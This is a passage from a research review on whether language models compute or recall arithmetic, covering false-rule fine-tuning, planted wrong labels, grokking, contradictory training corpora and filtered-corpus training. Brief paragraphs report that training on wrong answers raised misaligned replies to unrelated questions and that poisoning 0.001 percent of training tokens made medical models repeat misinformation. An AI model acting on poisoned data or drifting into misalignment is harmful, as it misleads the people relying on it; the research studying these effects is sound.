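| All 32 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| First 20 | 95.3 | 84.0 |
| First 15 | 94.8 | 57.4 |
| First 10 | 94.4 | 17.0 |
| First 5 | 90.9 | 7.5 |
| Last 20 | 93.4 | 84.3 |
| Last 15 | 86.6 | 76.6 |
| Last 10 | 85.5 | 71.6 |
| Last 5 | 77.1 | 64.8 |

When Chen and colleagues trained only the first five layers, the model learned the expressions but almost none of the word problems. They infer that the deeper layers apply the rule. But training the first 20 layers worked as well as training all of them, so the last 12 didn't have to change. The model may have learned a trick in the early layers that depends on what an expression looks like, such as treating 4 + 6 as 4 + 8, and a word problem wouldn't trigger that trick.

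The bottom row fits the translation objection well. Training only the last five layers was enough for 64.8 percent of the word problems. The first 27 layers had not changed, so they still processed each problem as they had before fine-tuning. The last five could have done the whole calculation, but changing an answer that the earlier layers had already found would have been simpler.

Cheng and colleagues found independent evidence about the order of these steps. They copied Llama-3 8B's internal state at one layer while it read one problem and inserted it at the same layer while it read another. When they inserted the state from a story about *x* − *y* into a story about 5 + 3, the model shifted toward 2, the answer to 5 − 3. The shift occurred when they used layers around 13 to 15. The numbers reached the final position in the text at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at about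 layer 18. The model therefore represents "subtract" in a form that works across different stories, with or without numbers. This supports a shared route, and the experiment involved no misleading training. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the strongest evidence of abstract rules in the middle layers.

### An old mechanism or a new one?

Chen and colleagues argue that because the fine-tuning data contained no word problems, the transfer must rely on a mechanism that the models already had. This is convincing for the step that turns a story into an expression, which a model could hardly learn from expressions alone. It is less convincing for the step that produces the false answer, because fine-tuning might have either changed the model's method of adding or kept that method and added a correction.

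Several results suggest that fine-tuning adds a correction and leaves the old method in place. Chen and colleagues got similar scores with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. With a very small set, Llama-3.1-8B still got 94.2 percent of the word problems right and Llama-3.2-3B got 88.3 percent. In an earlier paper, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds what they call a wrapper, a minimal change that makes a capability look modified. After a little further training on a task that needed the old capability, the models soon used it again. The same test would work for false arithmetic. If a misled model returned to ordinary sums after far fewer examples than it took to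 mislead it, the old method had probably survived.

Fine-tuning on wrong answers that follow no single rule also seems to leave the model's old knowledge in place. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on sets of wrong solutions to grade-school word problems, ranging from slightly wrong to nonsensical. On new problems, the model wrote answers about as wrong as those in its training data. But when choosing between a true and a false answer, it still gave the true one a higher probability.

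Training on worse errors also raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, from 4 percent with the mildest errors to over 60 percent with the worst. Chen and colleagues didn't test for misalignment, but they noticed that misleading training somewhat impaired everyday conversation. A misled model can therefore differ from the original in more than its arithmetic, which makes it a less reliable guide to how the original worked.

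### A control without a rule

Chen and colleagues counted only the exact answers that the false rule predicts, and the study by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also shows why this matters. A model can learn to give wrong answers in general, so lower ordinary accuracy on word problems wouldn't show that it had learned a particular rule.

Chen and colleagues did not run a stricter control, in which each pair of numbers would have an arbitrary answer, such as 4 + 6 = 37 and 4 + 7 = 15, with no pattern to learn. The model would then be given word problems about the same pairs. If it answered that a farmer with 4 cows who buys 6 more has 37, the answer could only have come from memory, which would show that transfer does not require a method of calculating. If false rules carried over to word problems but arbitrary answers did not, that would be much better evidence that the shared step is a procedure.

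They also drew most of the numbers in the word problems from the range used in fine-tuning, and they don't report how many of the same pairs appeared in both. Memorization probably explains little of the transfer, because models would struggle to memorize thousands of answers in two passes through the data. Training on small numbers and testing on larger ones would show whether it contributed.

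## Training from scratch with some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues gave their models false answers that all followed one rule, so the models could learn the rule instead of memorizing each answer. Random false answers follow no rule, so a model can reproduce them only by memorizing them. In machine learning, the answer attached to a training example is called its label, and wrong answers in a training set are called label noise.

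Label noise lets researchers measure recall and computation separately in one model. Suppose a model trains from scratch on sums, a few with random wrong answers. If it later repeats those wrong answers, it has memorized them. If it also solves sums that weren't in its training data, it has learned something more than a list of answers. Training from scratch also means that researchers know exactly what the training data contained, which they rarely do with a pretrained model. However, when the model correctly answers a training sum that was labeled correctly, researchers still can't tell whether it recalled the answer or computed it.

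### Random labels on photographs

The method goes back to 2016, when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to the training pictures in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*). A network with 1.6 million weights learned the random label of every training picture but got only 9.8 percent of new pictures right, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network again got every training picture right, but it also got 85.8 percent of the new ones. A perfect score on the training set therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned anything general.

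When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still learned all of them, and accuracy on new pictures declined steadily as the share of random labels grew. Evidently a network can store arbitrary answers and learn a real pattern at the same time. Photographs are a poor test of computation, though, because a network may recognize a new cat by its resemblance to cats it has stored, whereas arithmetic has an exact rule.

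### Four-digit addition with planted errors

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models to add two numbers between 1000 and 4999. The training set contained 40,000 of the 16 million possible pairs. In 5 percent of these sums, the researchers replaced the answer with a random number that was wrong in every digit. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the replacement was 7143. Each corrupted sum had 7 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 5,103 possible wrong answers, so random guessing among them would, on average, match fewer than one of the 2,000 replacements.

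By the end of training, the model gave nearly all the planted answers and also solved nearly all of 10,000 new sums. It learned to add before it learned the planted answers. By step 4,000 of 12,000, it gave the true answer to almost all the corrupted sums, although the training set paired them only with wrong answers. It began to switch to the planted answers after step 5,000, by which time it had gone through the training set about 250 times. Before the switch, it did about as well on the corrupted sums as on new ones, as one would expect if it was computing both.

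Du and colleagues focused on the first digit of each answer, which is easier to get right without adding. The training set contained, on average, one sum from every 20-by-20 block of number pairs, so a sum such as 3012 + 2473 probably had a close neighbor, such as 3005 + 2481, whose answer also starts with 5. A model that copied the first digit from neighboring sums would usually be right.

Another of their tests shows that copying isn't the whole explanation. After the model had memorized the planted answers, the researchers gave it corrupted sums with the correct first digit already filled in, as in "3012+2473=5". The model completed the true sum almost every time. It must have computed the last digits rather than copied them, because they differ between neighboring sums. So the model could still do the addition for sums whose wrong answers it had memorized when given the correct first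 digit.

### The true answer inside the model

A model might recognize a corrupted sum and skip the addition, or it might add as usual and then replace the result. To find out which, Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which takes the model's internal state at an earlier layer and applies the prediction step normally used on the last layer. One layer before the end, this gave the true first digit for about 50 percent of the corrupted sums and the planted one for about 10 percent. At the last layer, the figures were about 0 and 100 percent. They found the same pattern in a model with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, when they trained it from scratch on the same task.

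The 50 percent figure doesn't show that the model had finished adding by that layer. About half of the sums in this range carry a 1 into the thousands, so a model that added only the two leading digits would also get the first digit right half the time. But a model that looked up the planted answers wouldn't have to add even the leading digits.

### Removing the intermediate person

The second task shows more directly whether a memorized answer depends on computation. The model had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Its training text stated that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so the answer is Helen. Du and colleagues invented three groups of 20 people and 20 relations, which gave 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 questions. They trained the model on 6,400 of these after replacing 5 percent of the answers with random people.

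To answer a new question, the model has to identify the intermediate person, here Drew. It could answer a corrupted question without identifying Drew, by linking the words of the question directly to the planted name.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the intermediate person from the model's internal state at a given layer. They repeatedly erased the information the classifier used until its accuracy fell below 10 percent, then let the model continue from the altered state. As expected, the model became much less likely to answer new questions correctly. It also became substantially less likely to give the planted answers, though this effect was smaller. The researchers also mapped which internal connections mattered for each kind of question. The connections that mattered for new questions were mostly a subset of those that mattered for memorized answers.

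The erasure may have removed more than information about Drew. Adam and "mentor" together determine Drew, so a classifier could identify Drew partly from information about the question itself, and erasing that information would make the question harder to recognize. The experiment shows that the memorized answers depend on much of the same information as the computed ones, but it is weaker evidence that the model has to work out "Drew" before it can recall the planted name.

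### How the model stores an exception

For addition, Du and colleagues compared the finished model with a copy saved at step 1,000, before it had memorized the planted answers. In one example, they planted 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this planted answer responds to sums in certain ranges, much like the heuristics other researchers have found in pretrained models. Its activity on 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 in the early copy to 0.18 in the finished model, while its overall pattern of responses stayed largely the same.

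Replacing the activity of neurons in the higher layers with activity from the early copy greatly weakened the planted answers but hardly affected new sums. The model had apparently stored each wrong answer as a set of small exceptions to its way of adding, which would explain why memorizing 2,000 errors did so little harm to its arithmetic.

These exceptions don't work like entries in a lookup table. Two of the model's attention heads read the thousands digits, and disabling them greatly worsened performance on new sums but had a smaller effect on planted answers. Disabling two others, which read the hundreds digits, affected planted answers about as much as disabling the first pair did, but had little effect on new sums. If the model had to match every digit to retrieve a planted answer, disabling either pair should have made retrieval fail.

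A model can therefore use both recall and computation on a single question, and recall can depend on computation. This complicates two common inferences. A model that repeats a memorized answer may still be able to compute the right one, as this model did once it had the first digit. Disabling part of a model's arithmetic can also remove a memorized answer, so losing an answer this way doesn't necessarily mean the model was computing it.

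### Grokking: when memorization comes first

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found the opposite order in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With 97 numbers, from 0 to 96, 60 + 50 is 13 because 110 − 97 = 13. The researchers gave a small network each number as a separate symbol, so the notation didn't show that 61 comes before 62. They trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible division problems and tested it on the rest. It got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps but needed almost a million steps to do as well on the test problems. They named this delayed generalization "grokking".

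Such long delays were typical only when the training set was barely large enough for the network to learn the rule. With more data, accuracy on training and test problems rose closer together. For one operation, when the training set was near that minimum size, removing 1 percent of the data increased the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared 384 configurations of small networks and found that doubling the data made generalization about four times as fast, while doubling the network's width made it only about 1.2 times as fast.

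### Why the order differs

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat the order as depending on whether a model memorizes or generalizes faster. They measured how long small models took to generalize in modular division and how long models of the same size took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Small models memorized slowly, so they learned the rule first and showed no delay, while larger models memorized faster and therefore grokked.

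The number of passes through the data needed to memorize it was roughly

*T* = 12.07 × *e*<sup>11.1*f*</sup>,

where *f* is the fraction of the model's storage capacity that the random labels would fill. A model that needs half its capacity takes about 3,100 passes, while one that needs a tenth takes about 37. Song and Ye found that models began to grok at around the size where memorization became faster than generalization, although the prediction was consistently somewhat off.

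More data should favor learning the rule, because each new example adds to what a model has to memorize but not to the rule. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) supports this with an experiment. Each training answer was a table of scores comparing two short strings of letters, which the model could compute, followed by four random binary digits, which it had to memorize. With few examples, the model learned both parts at a similar pace and failed on new strings. With many examples, it learned the table first, even though the random part was much shorter. Differences between examples can't explain this order, because both parts belonged to the same answer.

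This may be why Du and colleagues' model learned to add before it memorized the errors. Its training set was more than eight times as large as the one for modular division. The model also received numbers as digits, so training on one sum could help with others that shared digits. Du and colleagues didn't vary either factor, so this explanation is untested for their task.

The race doesn't explain why a network that already gets every training problem right would go on to learn the rule. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to weight decay, which many training methods use to push weights toward zero. The weights needed for memorizing grow with the number of examples, while those needed for the rule do not. Once the training set is large enough, the rule gives the same answers with smaller weights, so training gradually shifts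 the network toward it. In their simulation, the delay appeared only when the rule was also slower to learn. They correctly predicted from this theory that a network that had grokked would go back to memorizing if trained further on a small enough part of the data.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues didn't use it in the run that took almost a million steps. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) proposes another cause, the random order in which networks usually receive their training examples. In its experiment, a network trained on the examples in a structured order began to generalize in the first pass, while one trained on them in random order didn't generalize within 5,000 passes.

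The change inside a network may also be less sudden than the rise in its test scores. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, separated the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into an answer, from the earlier layers. The earlier layers improved gradually throughout training, while the last layer adapted to the training examples faster. "Memorization first" therefore accurately describes a grokking network's answers, but the network may be making progress toward the rule long before its test scores rise.

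### Can researchers separate the two?

*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which recall did not depend on computation. The researchers trained a small network on modular addition with 35 percent of the labels randomized, and it learned both the wrong answers and the rule. Some of its neurons had weights that rose and fell in regular waves, which is how such networks do modular addition. The network could no longer solve new sums when the researchers removed these neurons first, but it kept the wrong answers. When they instead started with the other neurons, removing them one by one, it lost the wrong answers and could still solve new sums.

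So the dependence that Du and colleagues observed isn't universal. The two studies used different tasks, networks and noise levels, and it is unclear which difference matters most. Training methods matter too. With enough weight decay, the network that Doshi and colleagues trained still gave the true answers to the corrupted sums at the end of training, so it scored about 65 percent on the training set and 100 percent on new sums.

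Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, had less success separating the rule from the memorized answers by removing neurons. They trained wider networks, with a more common type of neuron, on modular addition with up to 80 percent wrong labels. Removing neurons improved accuracy on new sums only modestly, because most of the network contributed to both the rule and the memorized answers. Keeping all the neurons but reducing each one's weights to their single strongest wave worked better. A network filtered this way solved new sums almost perfectly, even after training with 80 percent wrong labels.

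The researchers based the filter on the known solution, but the filter didn't supply the rule itself. It kept only waves that were already in the weights. The rule also requires the waves for the two inputs and the answer to line up in a particular way, and they approximately did, although the filter didn't impose this. The network had learned the rule, but the memorized errors masked it. A poor score on new problems can therefore underestimate what a model has learned.

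Liu and Lu also tried a simpler filter on a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8 to 87.8 percent, while the share of planted answers the model still gave fell from 100 to 36.8 percent.

### From small networks to language models

Each of these networks learned one narrow task from a small training set that it saw hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a large language model learns many tasks together and sees most of its text about once. Du and colleagues also used low noise levels, of 2 to 10 percent, and studied only answers given without written steps. Random errors are probably easier to distinguish from a rule than many real mistakes, because real mistakes can follow a consistent false rule.

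In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights, using ten copies saved at different points in pretraining. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low. Accuracy on related test questions generally rose later. The delay differed between groups of texts and was longer for math and code than for common-sense questions.

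This is weaker evidence of memorization than a planted error would be because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model can have a low loss on text it hasn't seen. They also focused on test questions that the model eventually answered consistently, and grouped them by when it began to do so. Accuracy in each group was therefore bound to rise at some point, and the measured delay depends on which training texts they matched with which questions. Planting random wrong answers in the pretraining corpus would give a more direct measure.

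## Training on corpora that contradict themselves

In the experiments with planted errors, each training sum had only one answer, right or wrong, whereas text on the web often gives both. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on text containing one correct and one wrong solution to each maths problem, then measured which solution the models made more probable. Both solutions are equally common, so frequency can't explain a preference for the correct one. A model could prefer it because it is correct, or only because correct answers follow a rule and most errors don't. To distinguish these explanations, Krestnikov also tried errors that follow a rule.

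### Two solutions to every problem

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and every solution is a short derivation. For example, the correct derivation for simplifying 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* multiplies out the bracket to get 6*x* + 15, then subtracts 4*x* to get 2*x* + 15.

In one version of the corpus, the second solution contains a random error, such as 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* = 2*x* + 11. The error varies from problem to problem, so a model can't predict it. In the other version, the errors are coherent, meaning that one false rule applies to every problem of a given type. One such rule is *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which turns 3(2*x* + 5) into 6*x* + 5 and the final answer into 2*x* + 5. A model that learns this rule can predict the wrong answer to a problem that wasn't in the corpus.

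The main models had a GPT-2-like design and between 3.5 million and 86 million weights. Krestnikov later repeated the comparison using a newer design with up to 3.08 billion weights.

### Why one wrong answer is not enough

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem a probability of 0.5 and each of four wrong answers 0.125. Right and wrong answers are equally probable overall, just as they were equally common in the training text. But a researcher who compares the right answer with only one of the wrong ones will find that it has 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 80 percent of their combined probability. If the researcher only checks which of the two is more probable, the right answer wins every time. This happens because the wrong answers split their half of the probability four ways, even though the model has no overall preference for the right answer.

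Each problem in Krestnikov's corpus has only one wrong solution, but the same thing happens there. A model that hasn't memorized the particular error will spread its probability over the errors that might have appeared, of which there are 12 for the average problem. Krestnikov therefore adds up all of them:

aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong<sub>1</sub>) + … + P(wrong<sub>*n*</sub>)).

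In the example with four wrong answers, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 50 percent, the neutral value.

When the errors in a corpus are split among different wrong answers, a model trained on it can be much more accurate than its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on fictional facts from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20 percent of the facts and made errors independently of the others. The model was right more than 80 percent of the time when it always gave its most probable answer, but its accuracy stayed near 20 percent when it sampled answers according to their probabilities. *Transcendence* (2024) had already reported that favoring the most probable outputs improves play in models trained on chess games.

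### Random errors and coherent errors

Here are Krestnikov's results for the main corpus, in percent. The paired comparison is the share of problems for which the model assigned a higher average probability per character to the correct solution than to the wrong one in the corpus.

| Weights | Random errors: paired comparison | Random errors: share against the error present | Random errors: aggregate share | Coherent errors: aggregate share |
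|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 65.5 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 76.0 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 80.3 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

For a model with 86 million weights, the correct solution's aggregate share against random errors was 9 points above neutral. The correct solution was 28 and 37 points above neutral on the two measures that use only one error. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, from a different generator, had an aggregate share of 59.4 percent.

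The smaller models had low shares because they are bad at the maths, not because they preferred wrong answers. Krestnikov trained models of the same sizes on a related corpus without any errors, where the share should be 100 percent. It was 99.7 percent for the largest model but only 64.1 percent for the smallest, which gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers that were not in its training data. The measure sums the probability of all possible errors, so being bad at the maths lowers a model's share.

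The aggregate share could also be too high, because it leaves out wrong answers that the generator can't produce. If a model gave 50 percent of the probability to the correct answer, 35 percent to the listed errors and 15 percent to other wrong answers, the share would be 0.5 / 0.85, or 59 percent, even with no preference for the correct answer. Krestnikov acknowledges that the test on error-free text doesn't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions. Reporting the total probability of the correct answer would settle the question. Without that figure, the 9 points are only weak evidence of a preference.

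The correct solution had no advantage over coherent errors at any model size. Each problem here has only one wrong answer, so splitting can't affect the result. The shares are slightly below 50 percent because the wrong solutions are a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among problems where both solutions have the same length, the largest model's share was 49.3 percent.

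### A false rule can be a procedure too

A share near 50 percent could mean that a model has learned both rules equally well or that it has learned neither. Changing the mixture helps to tell these apart. The smallest model preferred the false answer in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did. A model that had learned neither rule would be unlikely to respond this way. The pairs came from held-out problems, so the model couldn't have been recalling their answers. It had learned a false procedure, at least well enough to prefer the answers that procedure produces.

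A model can compute wrong answers by applying a false rule and recall right ones from its training text, so correctness doesn't distinguish computation from recall. Wrong answers can be better evidence of computation, because they are less likely to have appeared in the training text. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on false arithmetic for this reason. If a model gives many wrong answers to new problems, and all of them match one false rule, it is very likely applying that rule.

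It isn't clear whether Krestnikov's models do this when they write out their own solutions. The largest got 52.8 percent right after training on random errors and 35.5 percent after training on coherent ones, but the paper doesn't report how many of the wrong solutions followed the false rule. The difference is also hard to interpret, because choosing the most probable answer favors the correct one when the errors are scattered, as it did for the simulated experts. Even the largest model trained on random errors never solved a multi-step arithmetic problem, so all its correct solutions came from the other three types.

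### Errors that a model can learn to predict

Random and coherent errors differ in several ways, including the number of possible wrong answers. Krestnikov designed another experiment to vary only how each wrong answer is chosen. Every wrong answer is the correct product plus an offset. In the main condition, a fixed table lists an offset for each digit from 0 to 9, and the last digit of one number in the problem determines which offset applies. For example, if the table lists 3 for the digit 4, then 14 × 6 becomes 87 instead of 84. A model can learn this table. In other conditions, the offset depends on the sum of two or three digits, or on all the numbers in the problem, which is harder to learn.

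The table gives the aggregate percentage share of the correct answer on new problems. All rows except the one for a single rule count the same set of possible wrong answers.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 474 million weights | 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| By a single rule | 49.9 | 49.3 |
| From one digit | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| From the sum of two digits | 49.2 | Not tested |
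| From the sum of three digits | 48.8 | Not tested |
| From all the numbers | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| No wrong answers | 97.2 | 99.0 |

The share was above 50 percent when the models couldn't predict the wrong answer and well below 50 percent when one digit was enough to predict it. The models with 1.12 and 2.16 billion weights showed the same pattern.

The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer chosen by the digit. At 474 million weights, the correct answer had 65.1 percent of the two answers' combined probability. Together, the two averages suggest that the model gave about 43 percent of the probability to the correct answer, 23 percent to the chosen wrong answer and a third to all the others. When errors were random, the average wrong answer got less than 3 percent, so the model had clearly learned something about the table. If it had learned the table fully,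 it would have given almost nothing to the other wrong answers.

Krestnikov points out that the low share could reflect less confidence in the correct answer instead of a shift toward the false one. Checking this would require training the models again, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities and Krestnikov no longer has the models' weights. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the models may have learned multiplication better from one than from the other.

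### Withdrawn claims and one exception

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov claimed that models favor correct answers because a single correct rule describes the text more compactly than many separate errors do. If so, the preference should be stronger when the false system takes longer to describe. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim, and compression is now only the motivation for the work, though it is still in the title.

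The main evidence came from corpora with several false rules, one of which the generator picked at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised accuracy in the paired comparison from 47.0 to 79.1 percent because it split the wrong answers between the rules. The correct answer's aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. In another test, Krestnikov lengthened a table of offsets from 1 entry to 64. In a model with 86 million weights, the correct answer's share against the one error present rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent, while its aggregate share fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent.

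Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models of every size favor correct answers and that models slightly prefer incorrect ones when the errors are coherent. Small models showed no preference for correct answers on the main corpus, and the slight preference for coherent errors came from the length of the solutions.

The table with one entry is an exception to the main result. It adds the same number to every affected product, which makes it a coherent false rule. Even so, the correct answer's share was 55.6 percent in the largest model and 62.6 percent in the smallest. Length can't explain this, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The rule changes only the first multiplication in each derivation and leaves the remaining steps correct, so the training data may have contained correct arithmetic more often than false.

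Another result would fit that explanation. When Krestnikov added checks that linked false solutions to other kinds of problems, accuracy in the paired comparison rose from 47.2 to 70.9 percent in the smallest model and from 51.4 to 60.5 percent in the largest. But the paper gives no aggregate share for this test, so splitting may have contributed. If the explanation is right, a model is most likely to favor a false rule when nothing else in the text depends on the true one.

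Surrounding text can also help a model separate true from false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so the truth of one statement helps predict the next. The model first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false. In Krestnikov's main test, by contrast, the model gets only the problem, which gives no clue about whether a correct or wrong solution will follow.

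### Swapped names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov also used ordinary text, 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. One corpus had each name, date or number replaced with a random one of the same type. In the other, the replacements were consistent, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Half of the training text was true and half was altered.

With consistent replacements, the models assigned a higher probability to the true version of a new paragraph in 45.9 to 48.7 percent of pairs, so they did not favour the true version. This matches the result for the maths corpora, but the evidence is weaker because the altered paragraphs were about 28 characters longer and too few pairs had equal lengths to control for this.

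With random replacements, the models chose the true version in about 70 percent of pairs, but this score can't be interpreted as a preference for the truth. A typical paragraph has eight replaced items, each with many possible substitutes, so any particular false paragraph is extremely improbable. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training text would choose the true version nearly every time, so the neutral value is close to 100 percent, not 50.

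The aggregate share doesn't solve this problem. Krestnikov calculated it for paragraphs with a single name, which still had about 2,800 possible false versions. Even a model trained only on true text had a share of just 5.6 percent, because the small probabilities of so many alternatives added up.

### False facts in other training text

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 well-known facts, written in many styles. Some statements gave the true answer, and others gave one consistent false answer, such as Marseille as the capital of France. When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 percent when half were false, and to more than 55 percent when at least 90 percent were.

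These results agree with Krestnikov's finding that models give consistent false answers more often as those answers become more common in the training data. When true and false answers were equally common, the true ones probably kept some advantage because the models already knew them. But a false capital isn't a rule that a model can apply to new countries, so the experiment tests recall of false facts rather than use of a false procedure.

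A model may also learn a false answer for only one way of asking the question. One experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) removed the true versions of eleven facts from the training text and added 800 false examples of each. Two small models then gave the false answer to all 55 test prompts, including 11 that supplied the true one. But the larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, gave the true answer to 10 of 11 questions that reversed the fact, and it rejected all 11 false statements. It had learned to produce the false answers while retaining the true facts. However, the test prompts overlapped with the training text, which makes recall more likely.

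In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) examined the internals of models trained on contradictory biographies of invented people. Two biographies of the same person might name different universities, for example. They compared each model with a copy trained on only one biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both versions' predictions grew steadily more certain until layer 40. After that, only the predictions of the model trained on contradictions became less certain. Its two answers seem to compete late in the network, much as the planted sums replaced true ones near the last layer in the study by Du and colleagues.

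False text can affect a model even when it is a tiny part of the corpus. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that models repeated medical misinformation after it replaced 0.001 percent of their training tokens, while their benchmark scores did not change. This is consistent with frequency mattering, because so small a share of a corpus can still be a large share of its text on one subject.

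### Systematic errors in arithmetic

Two studies of arithmetic support the contrast between random and coherent errors. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), small models learned to add increasingly long numbers by training on their own answers. They still performed well on 19-digit sums after the researchers replaced up to 80 percent of the answers at that length with random ones. When both sets of answers were equally accurate, the models' own mistakes did more harm than random errors. One would expect this if those mistakes followed a pattern that the next round of training could pick up. Part of the difference may also come from splitting, because random errors are less likely to become the most probable answer.

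*A Tale of Tails* (2024) trained models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, using answers from an earlier model that were sometimes wrong. Models trained on correct answers kept learning new divisors as training continued, but those trained on the earlier model's answers never outperformed it. That corpus had no correct answers to the problems the earlier model got wrong, so the experiment shows that models can learn systematic errors, but it doesn't show which answer they would favor if the corpus contained both.

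### Languages with altered rules

Linguists have run a similar test with word order. They change a natural language by a rule that no human language follows, such as reversing every sentence, and train a model on the result. If models can learn only natural patterns, these "impossible languages" should be much harder for them to learn.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared altered versions of English in *Scaling Makes It Possible* using perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. When a fixed rule shuffled the words, perplexity was 21.8 percent higher than on ordinary English in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 17.0 percent higher in the largest, which has 14 billion weights. When the shuffling was random, the gap was 33.6 percent in the smallest model and 39.3 percent in the largest. The larger model could make more use of the fixed rule, but no model can predict a random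 order. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned ordinary language, so the results don't show how well the models would have learned the altered versions from scratch.

Results for smaller models conflict. Jia and colleagues found that reversing the text raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1.1 percent. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 small ended with a loss of 0.83 on natural English, 1.81 on a reversed version and 1.63 on one with an artificial rule for negation. Training lasted fewer than 200 steps by the paper's count, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) trained GPT-2 models on nine languages and altered versions of them, and concluded that the models don't separate possible languages from impossible ones. A review, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs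 as models of human language* (2025), finds that models often learn many impossible languages as well as natural ones.

Each of these models trained on either the natural language or an altered one, never on a corpus that mixed the two. The experiments therefore test whether a model can learn an unnatural rule, which seems to depend more on how predictable the rule makes the text than on whether any human language uses it.

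## Withholding the examples of a skill

Researchers can remove the correct examples of a skill from a corpus instead of adding wrong ones. A model can't retrieve examples it was never trained on, so if it still performs the skill, it must get the answers some other way.

Failure without the examples doesn't prove that a model relies on recall, because it may have needed them to learn a procedure, just as a child needs some practice sums to learn how to carry. Success can also mislead if researchers leave related examples in the text, since a model that never saw 27 + 62 may have seen 62 + 27 and recalled that answer.

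### Removing a construction from English

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues introduced this method, filtered-corpus training, to the study of grammar in 2024. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they wrote rules to find the sentences containing it, deleted those sentences from a Wikipedia corpus, and trained a new model on the rest. They tested the model on pairs of sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), removing all the direct examples of a phenomenon generally had only modest effects.

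In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the rare phrase "let alone", as in "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate". The phrase resembles "and", but it usually needs a negative such as "not", and it can't join two full clauses. It also can't replace "and" in a cleft sentence such as "It is the blue crate and the red crate that I couldn't lift". The researchers trained models with 97 million weights on about 100 million words, in which the phrase occurs fewer than 300 times.

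For each of these three restrictions, they made the same change to a sentence with "let alone" and to one with "and". A model passed if the change lowered the probability of the "let alone" sentence more than that of the "and" sentence, after correcting for length and word frequency. It had to pass with the two colors in either order, so guessing would score 25 percent. The test of meaning used a second sentence about which crate was heavier. After "let alone", the heavier crate should be the red one. The scores below are in percent.

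| Removed from the text | Needs "not" | Can't join full clauses | Can't appear in a cleft | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6 | 88.1 | 96.5 | 4.9 |
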